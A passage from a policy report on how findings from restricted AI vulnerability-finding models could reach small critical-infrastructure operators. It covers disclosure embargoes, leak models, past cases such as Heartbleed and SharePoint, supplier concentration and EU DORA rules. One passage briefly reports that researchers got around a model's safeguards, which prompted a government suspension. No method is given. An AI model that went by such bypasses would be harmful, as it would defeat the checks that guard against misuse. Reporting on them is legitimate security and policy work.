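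States can solve the problem for their towns by buying statewide memberships, as eleven had done by February, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026). Texas's purchase lets more than 6,000 public bodies take part, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. That is more than the MS-ISAC's announced membership, so many of the eligible bodies have probably not signed up, or CIS doesn't count them individually. The purchase ran only through November 2026, so statewide memberships can come up for renewal quickly.

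The government saved little by ending the funding. *The Big Shift* puts federal support at $27 million in the year before the cut, or about $1,400 per member. Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) describes the cancelled partnership as worth $10 million, or a little over $500 per member. A town acting alone could not buy much security for $500 or $1,400.

CISA said it had moved to a new model of grants, free tools and free services for local governments, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025). The government had also argued that the MS-ISAC duplicated other federal programmes. That argument is partly fair, since a town can get free scans from CISA, but a scan can't replace an analyst whom the town's IT manager already knows.

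The MS-ISAC says it still collects enough data from its remaining members to produce good intelligence. That is plausible, because attackers often use the same methods everywhere, and a few thousand organisations should be enough to spot them. But the towns that left no longer receive that intelligence, and most of them had left before OpenAI's pilot with the MS-ISAC started.

### When there is no body at all

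Election offices no longer have their own ISAC. In early 2025, the Department of Homeland Security stopped funding the Elections Infrastructure ISAC, and CIS, which ran it too, stopped supporting it. A county election office may still get warnings through the MS-ISAC if its county or state pays for membership. The analysts there know government networks in general, but handling a flaw in a voting machine requires people who know how election staff store, test and transport the machines.

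Suppose a restricted model found such a flaw three weeks before an election. The maker could tell its customers, and state election officials could pass the warning on, but each state would have to check for itself whether the proposed workaround was safe and legal. A national body could do that once and would know whom to call in each state.

A sector without a trusted intermediary needs a different remedy from water or health. WaterISAC and Health-ISAC already have analysts and rules, so the cheapest improvement is to bring in more small members or send them simpler warnings through groups they already know. Paying membership fees does not help a sector with no ISAC to join. That sector first needs funding for analysts, and housing them in an organisation that operators already trust is usually quicker than building a new one. For election offices, the natural host is the MS-ISAC, provided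 its own funding holds.

Clinton reports that security chiefs from five sectors, including health, energy and finance, agree that smaller organisations cannot carry the burden alone. His group used AI tools to find common points in their separate reports, so the tools may have influenced the exact wording of the findings. He also notes that no economic mechanism exists to bring poorer essential operators up to a basic standard. The MS-ISAC's experience supports his point, since many members left once they had to pay.

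### Who could fill the gaps

Several other organisations could pass on findings where an ISAC is missing or reaches too few operators.

| Substitute | Reach among small operators | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State authorities | Wide | Too little money and staff |
| Trade associations | Wide | Few security analysts |
| Equipment makers | Mostly indirect, through installers | May not know who runs their products |
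| Contractors and monitoring firms | Wide for contractors, small for monitoring firms | Some contractors create the weaknesses |
| Insurers | Only operators they insure | Operators may hide problems from them |
| National cyber agencies | Open to all, but few respond | Staff cuts and distance from operators |
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Little so far | Led by very large companies |

#### States and trade associations

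State authorities helped Braham understand what had happened. The town's officials learned from Minnesota's IT teams that other towns had the same problem, and the state coordinated a response. A state also has legal authority over many of its utilities and can send people by car.

But state officials said they needed more money, staff and federal support to protect water, energy and healthcare, according to a September report by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers and the contractor GDIT (Jones, 2026, *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*). GDIT sells technology services to governments, so it has an interest in that conclusion. However, state officials told McLaughlin much the same, and said they still had a lot to do just to see what was happening on local systems. California's emergency office added that federal cuts had weakened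 the partnerships and technical support it relies on.

Trade associations have the widest reach. The NRWA's state affiliates have more than 70 times as many member utilities as WaterISAC. Their trainers already visit small towns to help with pipes, pumps and finances, so a superintendent is likely to take their calls. The affiliates don't have enough security analysts to judge a flaw in a controller, but WaterISAC can supply that expertise. The joint offer of free membership from the NRWA and WaterISAC therefore makes sense, and the association's staff could also phone utilities that never sign up. The callers would need only the instruction to disconnect a device, not the details of the flaw.

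#### Equipment makers, contractors and insurers

An equipment maker knows its product better than any ISAC does. It can say which of its models contain a flaw and, when no patch is possible, which workaround is safe. But installers often buy and set up the equipment, so the maker may have no contact at the utility.

The contractor who set up the pumps may be the only technical person the utility calls. Warning that contractor could protect every town it serves in one afternoon. But many contractors leave default credentials and weak passwords in place. Tom Dobbins, who runs WaterISAC, told Starks that an attacker can get into a utility through a contractor's poorly managed connection. A contractor who made that mistake may be slow to tell clients about it. Monitoring firms such as those working with the Water Watch Center are a safer choice for sensitive findings, but they serve far fewer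 utilities.

Insurers have a financial reason to pass on warnings, because they pay when a customer suffers an attack. Some cyber insurers already scan their customers' internet-facing systems and alert them to dangerous flaws. They can also require two-factor authentication as a condition of cover, which gets more attention than a bulletin would. However, a utility may not tell its insurer about an old controller if it expects a higher premium or a refused claim. Insurers are better at sending simple warnings than at collecting sensitive information, and they can't help operators that have no cyber insurance.

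#### National agencies in the United States and Europe

CISA also covers sectors that have no ISAC, and it offers some operators services as well as advice. In September 2025, WaterISAC's *Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity Shared Services Program* (2025) invited members to join a CISA scheme that provides commercial security services to detect threats and reduce vulnerabilities. Water was one of five eligible sectors. A related pilot for operators with OT had 20 places left, very few compared with the number of American water systems.

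The government's channels are not necessarily more secure than an ISAC's. In June 2026, Nextgov/FCW reported that hackers had breached a DHS information-sharing network. A company would have reason to ask what has changed since the breach before sending the government details of an unpatched flaw.

Europe relies more on a public agency to help secure its hospitals. In January 2025, the European Commission published an action plan under which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would set up a support centre for hospitals and an early-warning service. The plan also suggested vouchers to help smaller hospitals pay for security. Errol Weiss, the security chief of Health-ISAC, has discussed how his organisation could collaborate on the plan.

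This arrangement is attractive for findings from restricted models because ENISA has had access to Mythos since the June expansion. A single agency could therefore learn of a flaw in a hospital product and warn hospitals in every member state, whether or not they had paid for membership. ENISA would still need help from national authorities, because a small hospital in rural Portugal is unlikely to take a scanner offline because of an English email from an agency it has never dealt with.

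#### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Some of the largest American operators have lost faith in the government's willingness and ability to help them. In February 2026, JPMorganChase, Mastercard, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and others launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. Its biggest goal is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

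Its strength is that a bank, a phone company and a power company can plan together for an attack that affects all three, which is harder through separate ISACs. At least one member, JPMorganChase, has been in Glasswing since the beginning and could share what it learned there.

The Alliance is less suited to helping small operators. Its November guidance told chief executives to decide which assets matter most and to test how they would respond and recover (Geller, 2026, *Infrastructure security alliance tells CEOs to prioritize assets, test response and recovery*). That is good advice for a power company with a planning department, but in a town like Braham, the person who needs advice is the one who runs the pump. The Alliance would have to go through the NRWA or the state to reach them.

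## Whom to tell before a patch exists

In the invented example, an early warning would have let the water utility switch off remote access during the two weeks before the patch. But the warning may have to pass through a sector body, a trade association and a contractor, and any of them could forward it to the wrong person. An attacker who obtains it can break into any utility that hasn't acted yet. Each additional recipient can protect itself sooner, but may leak the flaw and endanger the others.

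### Disclosure deadlines

The maker of the flawed product has to know first, because it writes the patch. A deadline for publishing the flaw gives the maker a reason to hurry and limits how long users go without knowing about the danger. But the deadline can pass before the patch is ready. In 2015 Google published a Microsoft flaw before Microsoft could patch it, and Microsoft accused Google of wanting a "gotcha" moment, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*.

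On 13 November 2026, Google's Project Zero stopped waiting an extra 30 days after a patch before publishing a flaw's details. It now publishes them 90 days after reporting the flaw, whether or not a patch exists. This period falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). If a vendor issues a patch on day 85, the details now come out on day 90 instead of day 115.

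Silvanovich (2026) gives the team's reasons in *Policy and Disclosure*. AI models help attackers find flaws faster, so somebody else is more likely to discover a flaw during its embargo. Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. A vendor's severity rating will not change the date, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw.

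Short deadlines suit products that update themselves better than equipment like the hospital scanner in the invented example, whose maker needs nine weeks from the first report to release an update. If the finder published on day 30, attackers could read the details 33 days before the hospital could get the update. Project Zero may still allow extra time for hardware flaws, but the scanner's software would not obviously qualify.

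Holt (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that small open-source projects also need some notice. An AI model could find a flaw in such a project, but that doesn't mean anyone is looking for it. Holt wouldn't expect 90 days' notice, "but a few would be nice", because a maintainer has to test even an AI-written fix before releasing it.

### How a patch shows attackers the flaw

Much of the secrecy ends when the patch comes out. Suppose the old version of the remote-access component accepts login messages of any length, and the new version rejects those longer than 64 characters. Anyone who compares the two learns that a long message can be used to attack the old version. *CyberBinGym* (2026) explains that this work used to take an expert days or weeks. Silvanovich now considers it a "reasonable, though imperfect" assumption that attackers need no time at all. If so, waiting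 45 days after a patch, which Anthropic describes as the industry's convention, does little against capable attackers.

Open-source projects often reveal a flaw even sooner, because anyone can read changes to the code. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 26,803 flaws with patches on GitHub, a site where developers share code. In 97.1% of cases, developers posted the fix before the flaw's CVE record appeared, with a median lead of 18 days. An operator that waits for the CVE record may give an attacker who watches the code a head start of more than two weeks.

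The available figures measure different things, but all show that attackers move quickly. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data in which the median time from disclosure to the first exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025 and 2026. Google's security firm Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit in 2025 was −7 days, which means that attackers often struck before any patch existed (Kutscher, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, 2026).

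Defenders are much slower. They take a median of 87 days to patch known exploited flaws, according to figures from the ratings company Moody's reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026).

The attack times cover only flaws that somebody exploits. Householder and colleagues studied 75,807 flaws and found public exploit code for 3,164, or 4%. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) notes that the code appeared after a median of two days but a mean of 91, so a few slow cases can change an average a great deal. It is also unclear how much AI has contributed. The data in *Certifying Ghosts* don't prove that AI caused the acceleration, and Kutscher doesn't attribute the breaches of 2025 directly to AI. But by September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found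 that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation.

### A simple model of leaks

The numbers in this model are illustrative. Suppose each recipient has a probability p of leaking the flaw before the patch, independently of the others. The probability that none of n recipients leaks is

(1 − p)^n

| Recipients | Nobody leaks, if p is 0.1% | Nobody leaks, if p is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 99.5% |
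| 200 | 82% | 98% |
| 5,000 | under 1% | 61% |

The first two rows roughly match Glasswing's size before and after its June expansion, while a warning to small utilities could easily go to 5,000 recipients. The result for the largest group depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told the US Senate that CERT/CC had privately notified organisations in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years, and that he knew of only a few resulting leaks. This suggests p is low, but many of those cases probably had few recipients, and a recipient who quietly sells a flaw may escape notice.

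A longer embargo is also more likely to leak. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in any given week, 200 recipients have an 82% chance of keeping it for one week but only a 9% chance of keeping it for twelve. CERT/CC likewise advises shorter embargoes when more parties are involved.

Early notice helps only recipients who can apply a workaround. Suppose 5,000 utilities use the flawed component, 30% of them can apply a workaround, and there is a 30% chance that attackers find the flaw on their own before the patch. If only the maker is told, the expected number of utilities exposed to attackers who know about the flaw is 5,000 × 0.30 = 1,500. If all 5,000 utilities receive the details, a leak is almost certain, and the 3,500 that can't apply the workaround are exposed, which is more than twice as many.

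More generally, if a leak is certain once everyone knows, telling everyone reduces harm only when

q > 1 − s

where q is the chance that attackers find the flaw anyway and s is the share of operators that can protect themselves. In this example, q would have to exceed 70%. If no workaround exists, s is zero and sending operators the details cannot help.

If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, q is 1, and a warning helps even if few operators can act on it. The warning can stay useful for weeks. Mosk cites a finding that flaws stay unpatched for a median of 9 days and a mean of 34 after someone detects an attack.

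### Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, encryption software that much of the web relies on. It let attackers read secrets from a server's memory. Google had created a patch by 21 March 2014 but told OpenSSL only on 1 April, according to a timeline in the Illawarra Mercury. CloudFlare had patched its servers on 31 March, and Akamai, another company that carries web traffic, followed on 4 April. Amazon Web Services, Yahoo, Cisco and Australia's national response team had no warning before OpenSSL announced the flaw on 7 April. Yahoo services such as the photo site Flickr remained vulnerable for up to 48 hours.

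The early warnings seem to have spread through personal contacts. People close to the companies said Facebook and CloudFlare probably heard because they regularly talked to Google's security engineers. Patrick Gray, a security analyst, thought Google was right to fix its own servers first, and warned that groups with advance notice "always leak like sieves". He preferred to rely on personal trust. Relying on trust may well limit leaks, but it would exclude anyone without friends at the right companies, including nearly every rural hospital and water utility.

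The embargo ended because a Finnish company, Codenomicon, independently found the same flaw. OpenSSL feared that if two groups had found it, attackers might have too. AI models make independent discovery more likely, however well the first recipients keep the secret.

### Spectre and Meltdown

In June 2017 researchers reported Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of nearly all modern processors. A program could use them to read another program's secrets. This was especially dangerous in cloud data centres, where customers share machines. The companies involved planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but the news came out on 3 January.

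Intel told some large customers about the CPU flaws, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, before it told the US government, according to The Register's *Intel alerted Chinese cloud giants 'before US govt' about CPU bugs* (2018). SecurityWeek reported that none of the companies that Congress questioned had notified US-CERT, the government's response team, or CERT/CC before the flaws became public. IBM and Arm said they had contacted the government in some way, according to MeriTalk (2018). Intel replied that it had planned to brief officials but the news broke first. This explanation is only partly convincing, because the embargo had lasted about six months.

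Microsoft, Google and Amazon had early notice and used it to protect their cloud customers before the details became public. Smaller cloud firms had to catch up, and DatacenterDynamics reported that several pooled their efforts after the news broke. DigitalOcean finished its protective work on 17 April, according to *A Message About Intel Security Findings* (Feinblum, 2018).

US-CERT first advised that only a new processor would fix Spectre, then changed its advice to installing the vendors' patches. An operator that followed the first version might have wasted a lot of money. Briefing US-CERT confidentially a week earlier could have prevented the mistake without telling any hospital or utility about the flaws.

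Some of the patches were also dangerous. Intel's updates made computers unstable, and Microsoft's first Meltdown patch for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion advised operators of industrial control systems not to install the updates without significant testing. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), two congressional committee chairmen warned that late notice increases the risk for companies that must test patches extensively. Hospitals and power companies are two examples.

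Manion called the process "reasonably successful" but thought the companies had put too much weight on preventing leaks. The companies, though fierce competitors, did keep the secret for several months before public clues began to appear in November 2017.

### Microsoft's early warnings

Since 2008 the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) has given security companies details of flaws shortly before Microsoft releases its patches. The companies build protections into their products, which can then block attacks on customers who don't know about the flaw. Details have leaked from the program before. In 2012 Microsoft accused a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, of breaking its confidentiality agreement and expelled it.

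In 2025 Microsoft investigated another possible leak. It had told MAPP members about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It saw the first attacks on 7 July, according to the Reuters report *Microsoft probes potential leak in SharePoint hack* (Business Day, 2025). ProPublica reports that Microsoft released the patch on 8 July. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which ran the contest where a researcher first demonstrated the flaw, called a leak from a member "the likeliest scenario". His evidence is circumstantial, and attackers could have found the flaw independently. The patch was also incomplete, so attackers could get around it.

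Microsoft then gave less detail in its warnings to members in China and other countries that require companies to report flaws to their governments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members now receive a general written description without code that demonstrates the attack (Paganini, *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China*, 2025).

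Microsoft now gives these members six hours' notice, while other members can get 24 hours and experienced ones five days. In the SharePoint case, the first warning came two weeks before the patch. Microsoft also requires members to report, 30 days after each release, which flaws they built protections for, and it can expel those that fall short. Sector bodies could copy that rule for members who receive sensitive findings, since a recipient that doesn't use a warning adds risk without benefit.

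### When earlier disclosure reduces harm

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models this trade-off with a public body that sets the disclosure deadline and a vendor that decides when to release the patch. The vendor typically patches later than would be best for society, so the public body shortens the deadline to speed it up. If some users can apply workarounds, the best deadline is shorter still. But total harm can then rise, because earlier disclosure exposes the users who can't protect themselves. In the invented example, early publication would help the bank and harm the water utility.

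Evidence from the same period supports both sides of the trade-off. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010) found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that patching a previously secret flaw caused a spike in attacks, evidently because attackers were learning from patches long before AI could help them.

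*Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a public body that warns everyone with an unregulated company that sells early warnings to its clients. The company almost always produces a worse result, because attacks on non-subscribers make a subscription more valuable and so give it an incentive to leak vulnerability information. A monitoring firm should therefore receive findings only under a contract that forbids leaking them, and a nonprofit sector body is usually a safer first choice.

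Mosk points out that the chance of someone finding a flaw is taken as a given in these models, and AI is raising that chance. If it rose from 30% to 80% in the utility example, telling only the maker would expose 4,000 utilities on average, while telling everyone would still expose 3,500. Himanshu Anand, a security expert quoted by The Decoder, argues that the 90-day convention was based on the assumption that the finder was probably the only person who had noticed the flaw. A long embargo gives less protection as it becomes more common for others to have noticed the flaw too.

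Faster attacks also make a leak more dangerous, because an attacker who gets the details may need hours instead of weeks to use them. So the embargo should be shorter, and each recipient should get only the details it needs. Operators also need some warning before the patch comes out. If attackers can study a patch in hours instead of weeks, a hospital has to line up someone to install it before the advisory comes out. Mosk found that attacks did not rise along with disclosures, which is somewhat reassuring about publishing flaws together with their patches.

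### Staged sharing

CERT/CC already notifies people in stages, beginning with the original maker and continuing with companies that build the component into their own products. In rare cases it also considers infrastructure operators and ISACs. For findings from restricted models, the stages could look like this:

| Who | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The maker, and makers of products that contain the component | Full details and a way to reproduce the flaw | Immediately |
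| Sector bodies, government responders and monitoring firms | Affected products, a tested workaround and a detection rule | A few days before the patch, or sooner if attacks begin |
| Operators | A plain instruction, an end date and a number to call | As soon as the sector body judges the workaround safe |

Glasswing's terms have allowed partners to send such warnings since May, if they follow disclosure norms. The sector body's copy of the warning would carry a restrictive Traffic Light Protocol label. The instruction to operators needs no such label if it is only, "Switch off remote access to your pumps until the 20th and call us with questions."

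Anyone who sends that message to 5,000 utilities should assume that attackers will read it. Suppose attackers have a 30% chance of finding the flaw on their own and, if they don't, a 5% chance of working it out from the message. The probability that they know is then 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5%. With 3,500 utilities still unable to act, about 1,170 are exposed on average, compared with 1,500 if only the maker knows and 3,500 if everyone gets the details. If the message gave attackers more than about an 18% chance of working out the flaw, sending it would expose more utilities on average than telling only the maker.

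That limit may be hard to meet. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's own AI agents could locate a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about. This also counts against Project Zero's trial policy of naming the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw (Willis, 2025). Companies further down the supply chain learn that a patch is coming, but attackers also learn where to search. An instruction to operators should therefore cover a broad class of equipment. "Switch off all remote access" reveals much less than the name of the component, but it inconveniences more utilities, so sector bodies can't use it every week.

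Staged sharing would have helped most with SharePoint. An instruction in early July to take SharePoint servers off the public internet would have protected organisations that followed it, both on 7 July, when the attacks began, and after 8 July, when the patch turned out to be incomplete. Sharing detection rules would still have been risky, because a rule has to describe the attack it detects. Microsoft's shorter notice reduces that risk but leaves members less time to build protections.

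For Spectre and Meltdown, briefing US-CERT and the ISACs before publication would have helped most. They could have given consistent advice on the first day and told industrial operators to test the updates before installing them. Instructing operators earlier would have achieved little, because most had no simple workaround. The smaller cloud firms should have been in the first group with their larger competitors, because they had to change their own systems to protect customers.

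Heartbleed is the hardest case for this approach. OpenSSL's advisory offered a workaround, rebuilding the software without its heartbeat feature, but if OpenSSL had sent that instruction early, attackers would have known exactly where to look. Jussi Eronen of Finland's national cybersecurity centre suggested telling vendors only that something major was coming on 7 April, so that they could prepare. That notice would have given Yahoo time to have engineers ready. Eronen also thought OpenSSL should have kept the flaw secret for longer after the second report. But with today's models, a second report is a good reason to send the workaround at once, because someone else may already have found the flaw and be exploiting it.

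## Dependence on a few suppliers, and what DORA does about it

Heartbleed threatened so many organisations at once because much of the web relied on one piece of software. Relying on the same few suppliers creates concentration risk, the danger that many organisations will fail together. Hospitals, utilities and banks share operating systems, cloud providers and remote-access tools, so one flaw or outage can affect thousands of them on the same day.

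Operators may also come to depend on a few suppliers for their defence. If most operators, or the security firms that look after them, rely on models from Anthropic or OpenAI to find flaws, they could all lose that help when a developer withdraws a model. Buch (2026), who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, told a member of the European Parliament that AI may amplify existing weaknesses if many institutions rely on the same models, cloud infrastructure or suppliers. Clinton reports that there is no mechanism for observing how heavily American infrastructure sectors depend on the same few models and cloud platforms.

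The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in financial firms, is the most detailed attempt so far to make this kind of dependence visible.

### How one failure reaches many operators

On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed procedures. The outage was caused by a product that customers had bought to protect themselves, and no attacker was involved.

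Every major cloud provider had at least one serious outage in 2025, although total hours of disruption fell by about 28%, according to Reinsurance News' *Critical cloud outage risk remains significant despite decline in occurrence*.

A simple calculation shows why sharing a supplier matters even if the supplier is no worse than others. Suppose N operators are divided equally among k suppliers, and each supplier has a probability p of failing badly in a given year, independently of the others. Then

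average number of operators hit = N × p

standard deviation = N × √(p(1 − p)/k)

With 5,000 utilities and a p of 2%, an average of 100 utilities are hit each year, however many suppliers there are. With ten suppliers, there is an 18% chance each year that at least one fails, and each failure hits 500 utilities. With one supplier, there is a 2% chance each year that all 5,000 are hit together. The standard deviation of the number hit each year is about 220 with ten suppliers and 700 with one.

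A rare large failure does more harm than many small ones because operators rely on each other for help. If a hospital's computers fail, it can send patients to the next hospital, unless that hospital uses the same supplier and its computers are down too.

Still, a large supplier may fail less often. If p is 1% for the single supplier, the average falls to 50 utilities a year. A rural hospital that moves its records from an old on-site server to a large cloud provider is probably safer, partly because the provider installs the patches. Splitting a sector among ten weak suppliers would therefore be a poor way to reduce concentration.

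AI models add a less visible shared weakness in the flaws they miss. Suppose two models each miss 10% of serious flaws. An operator that uses both misses only 1% if the models' misses are independent, but still misses 10% if the models were trained on much the same code and miss the same flaws. When a whole sector uses one model, every operator misses the same kinds of flaws, and an attacker can look for them with a different model.

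Faster patching can also make a shared failure more likely. In June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, warned in *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) that a flood of critical patches could force firms to choose between staying exposed and testing patches less. An operator can limit the danger by updating a few machines first and keeping a way to undo the update.

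### The suspension of June 2026

The suspension covered two models that Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026, the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards.

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

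The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that users could get similar help from other public models, and security leaders made the same argument in an open letter two days later. Anthropic later tested several of those models and found they could identify the same flaws. The government's side is harder to judge because, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted, it had not published the order. Anthropic has an interest in its own version, but anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could repeat the test.

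#### What defenders abroad lost

Many Glasswing members abroad already had the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the order affected only the two new models, which implies that these members kept it. But The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that European members of Glasswing, including NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, lost access without notice. It also reported that ENISA was still negotiating for access only days earlier, so its account of who lost what is not fully reliable.

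Anthropic could not restore foreign access without the US government's permission, so the European Commission opened talks with Washington. The British government asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported.

The order also sorted users badly. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* criticizes it for cutting off a French engineer defending a power grid while not covering a criminal with American citizenship.

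The harm from the suspension depended on how defenders were using the models. A company that scanned its code once a month could wait or use Claude Opus 4.8. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that companies that had built Fable 5 into daily work had to stop in the middle of a task. Patches and detection rules that operators had already deployed kept working. Dependence is therefore most dangerous for services that need the model every hour, such as automated monitoring at night.

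#### How access returned

On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American organisations that operate or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to the model. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to the other American and foreign Glasswing members. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 that day, and users worldwide regained access to it on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

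Fable 5 returned with stricter safeguards. Anthropic says a new filter blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also refuses harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. A defender can therefore lose some use of a tool even when the supplier keeps it running.

The legal precedent may outlast the suspension. The Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export, which Mayer Brown's lawyers call novel because the department's published opinions since 2009 had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, conclude that an administrative order can now remove a frontier model at any time, and that customers will usually have no remedy under their contracts.

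Using two American developers gives only partial protection against such an order. On the day the first Mythos 5 users regained access, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the request. A hospital that uses both companies is protected if one has an outage or goes bankrupt, but the US government can restrict both at once.

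A model that operators can download is harder to take away. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July. On a simulated company network, it completed a 32-step attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so the gap may be smaller in normal use. Kimi K3 could serve as a fallback for a large bank, but with 2.8 trillion parameters it needs far more computing power than a water utility owns. China could also stop its companies from releasing later versions.

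### What DORA requires of a financial firm

DORA (Regulation 2022/2554) has applied since 17 January 2025 and covers 20 types of financial firm, including banks, insurers and crypto-asset companies. Suppose the large bank in the invented example is in the EU and wants to use an AI developer's model to monitor its payment system for attacks.

Article 28 requires the bank to keep a register of all its contracts for information technology services. Supervisors can ask for it at any time. The register shows which suppliers support critical or important functions, meaning functions whose failure would seriously damage the bank's finances or services. The regulators' template also covers the important subcontractors behind the services that support these functions, so if the bank reaches the model through a cloud company, both the cloud company and the developer should appear.

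Before signing, the bank must assess concentration risk under Article 29. For a service that supports a critical or important function, it has to consider whether:

- the supplier would be hard to replace
- the bank would have several such contracts with the same supplier or closely connected ones

The bank then weighs the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as a second supplier. If a subcontractor is outside the EU, the bank must also consider the risks of a long supply chain. But Article 29 does not forbid a concentrated arrangement, and a bank may decide that the best model is worth the risk. The assessment also applies only to uses that support a critical function, which would probably include monitoring payments but might not include an occasional scan of an internal website.

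Article 28 also requires exit plans for critical or important functions. The bank must know how it would move to another supplier or take the work back in-house without interrupting its services, and must test the plan sufficiently. The contract must include a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

Article 45 allows financial firms to exchange information about cyber threats within trusted communities, under rules that protect confidentiality and personal data and respect competition law. Members have to tell their supervisor when they join or leave. Suppliers can take part if the community's arrangements allow it. DORA therefore permits the kind of sharing that FS-ISAC organises but doesn't require anyone to join or contribute.

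### How supervisors oversee the suppliers

DORA also lets regulators supervise the most important suppliers directly. Three EU regulators, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, choose these suppliers together. They are known jointly as the European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs). Under Article 31, they judge:

- how badly a large failure of the supplier would affect financial services
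- how important the firms that rely on it are to the financial system
- how far those firms depend on it for critical or important functions, directly or through subcontractors
- how hard it would be to replace

The ESAs published the first list of 19 critical ICT providers on 18 November 2025, using data from firms' registers, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The names below come from PwC Legal, PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* and FStech's *EU names 19 'critical' tech providers under DORA*. The grouping is approximate because several companies do more than one kind of work.

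| Main business | Designated suppliers |
|---|---|
| Cloud and business software | Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP |
| Consulting and IT services | Accenture, Capgemini, Kyndryl, NTT DATA, Tata Consultancy Services |
| Telecommunications | Colt, Deutsche Telekom, Orange |
| Data centres | Equinix, InterXion |
| Financial data and software | Bloomberg, Fidelity National Information Services, LSEG Data and Risk |

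Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on the list. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop AI models, but they are listed for their cloud services. DORA requires the ESAs to update the list every year, and their July 2026 statement on frontier AI mentioned no additions.

The absence of AI developers made sense in 2025, when few banks probably depended on one for a critical function. Supervisors can also oversee part of the risk through the cloud companies, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude. But overseeing those companies doesn't let supervisors inspect how Anthropic decides who keeps access. If many banks relied on the same model to detect attacks, its developer would start to meet the criteria in Article 31. If supervisors then designated the developer, DORA would let those banks keep using the model only if the developer had an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation.

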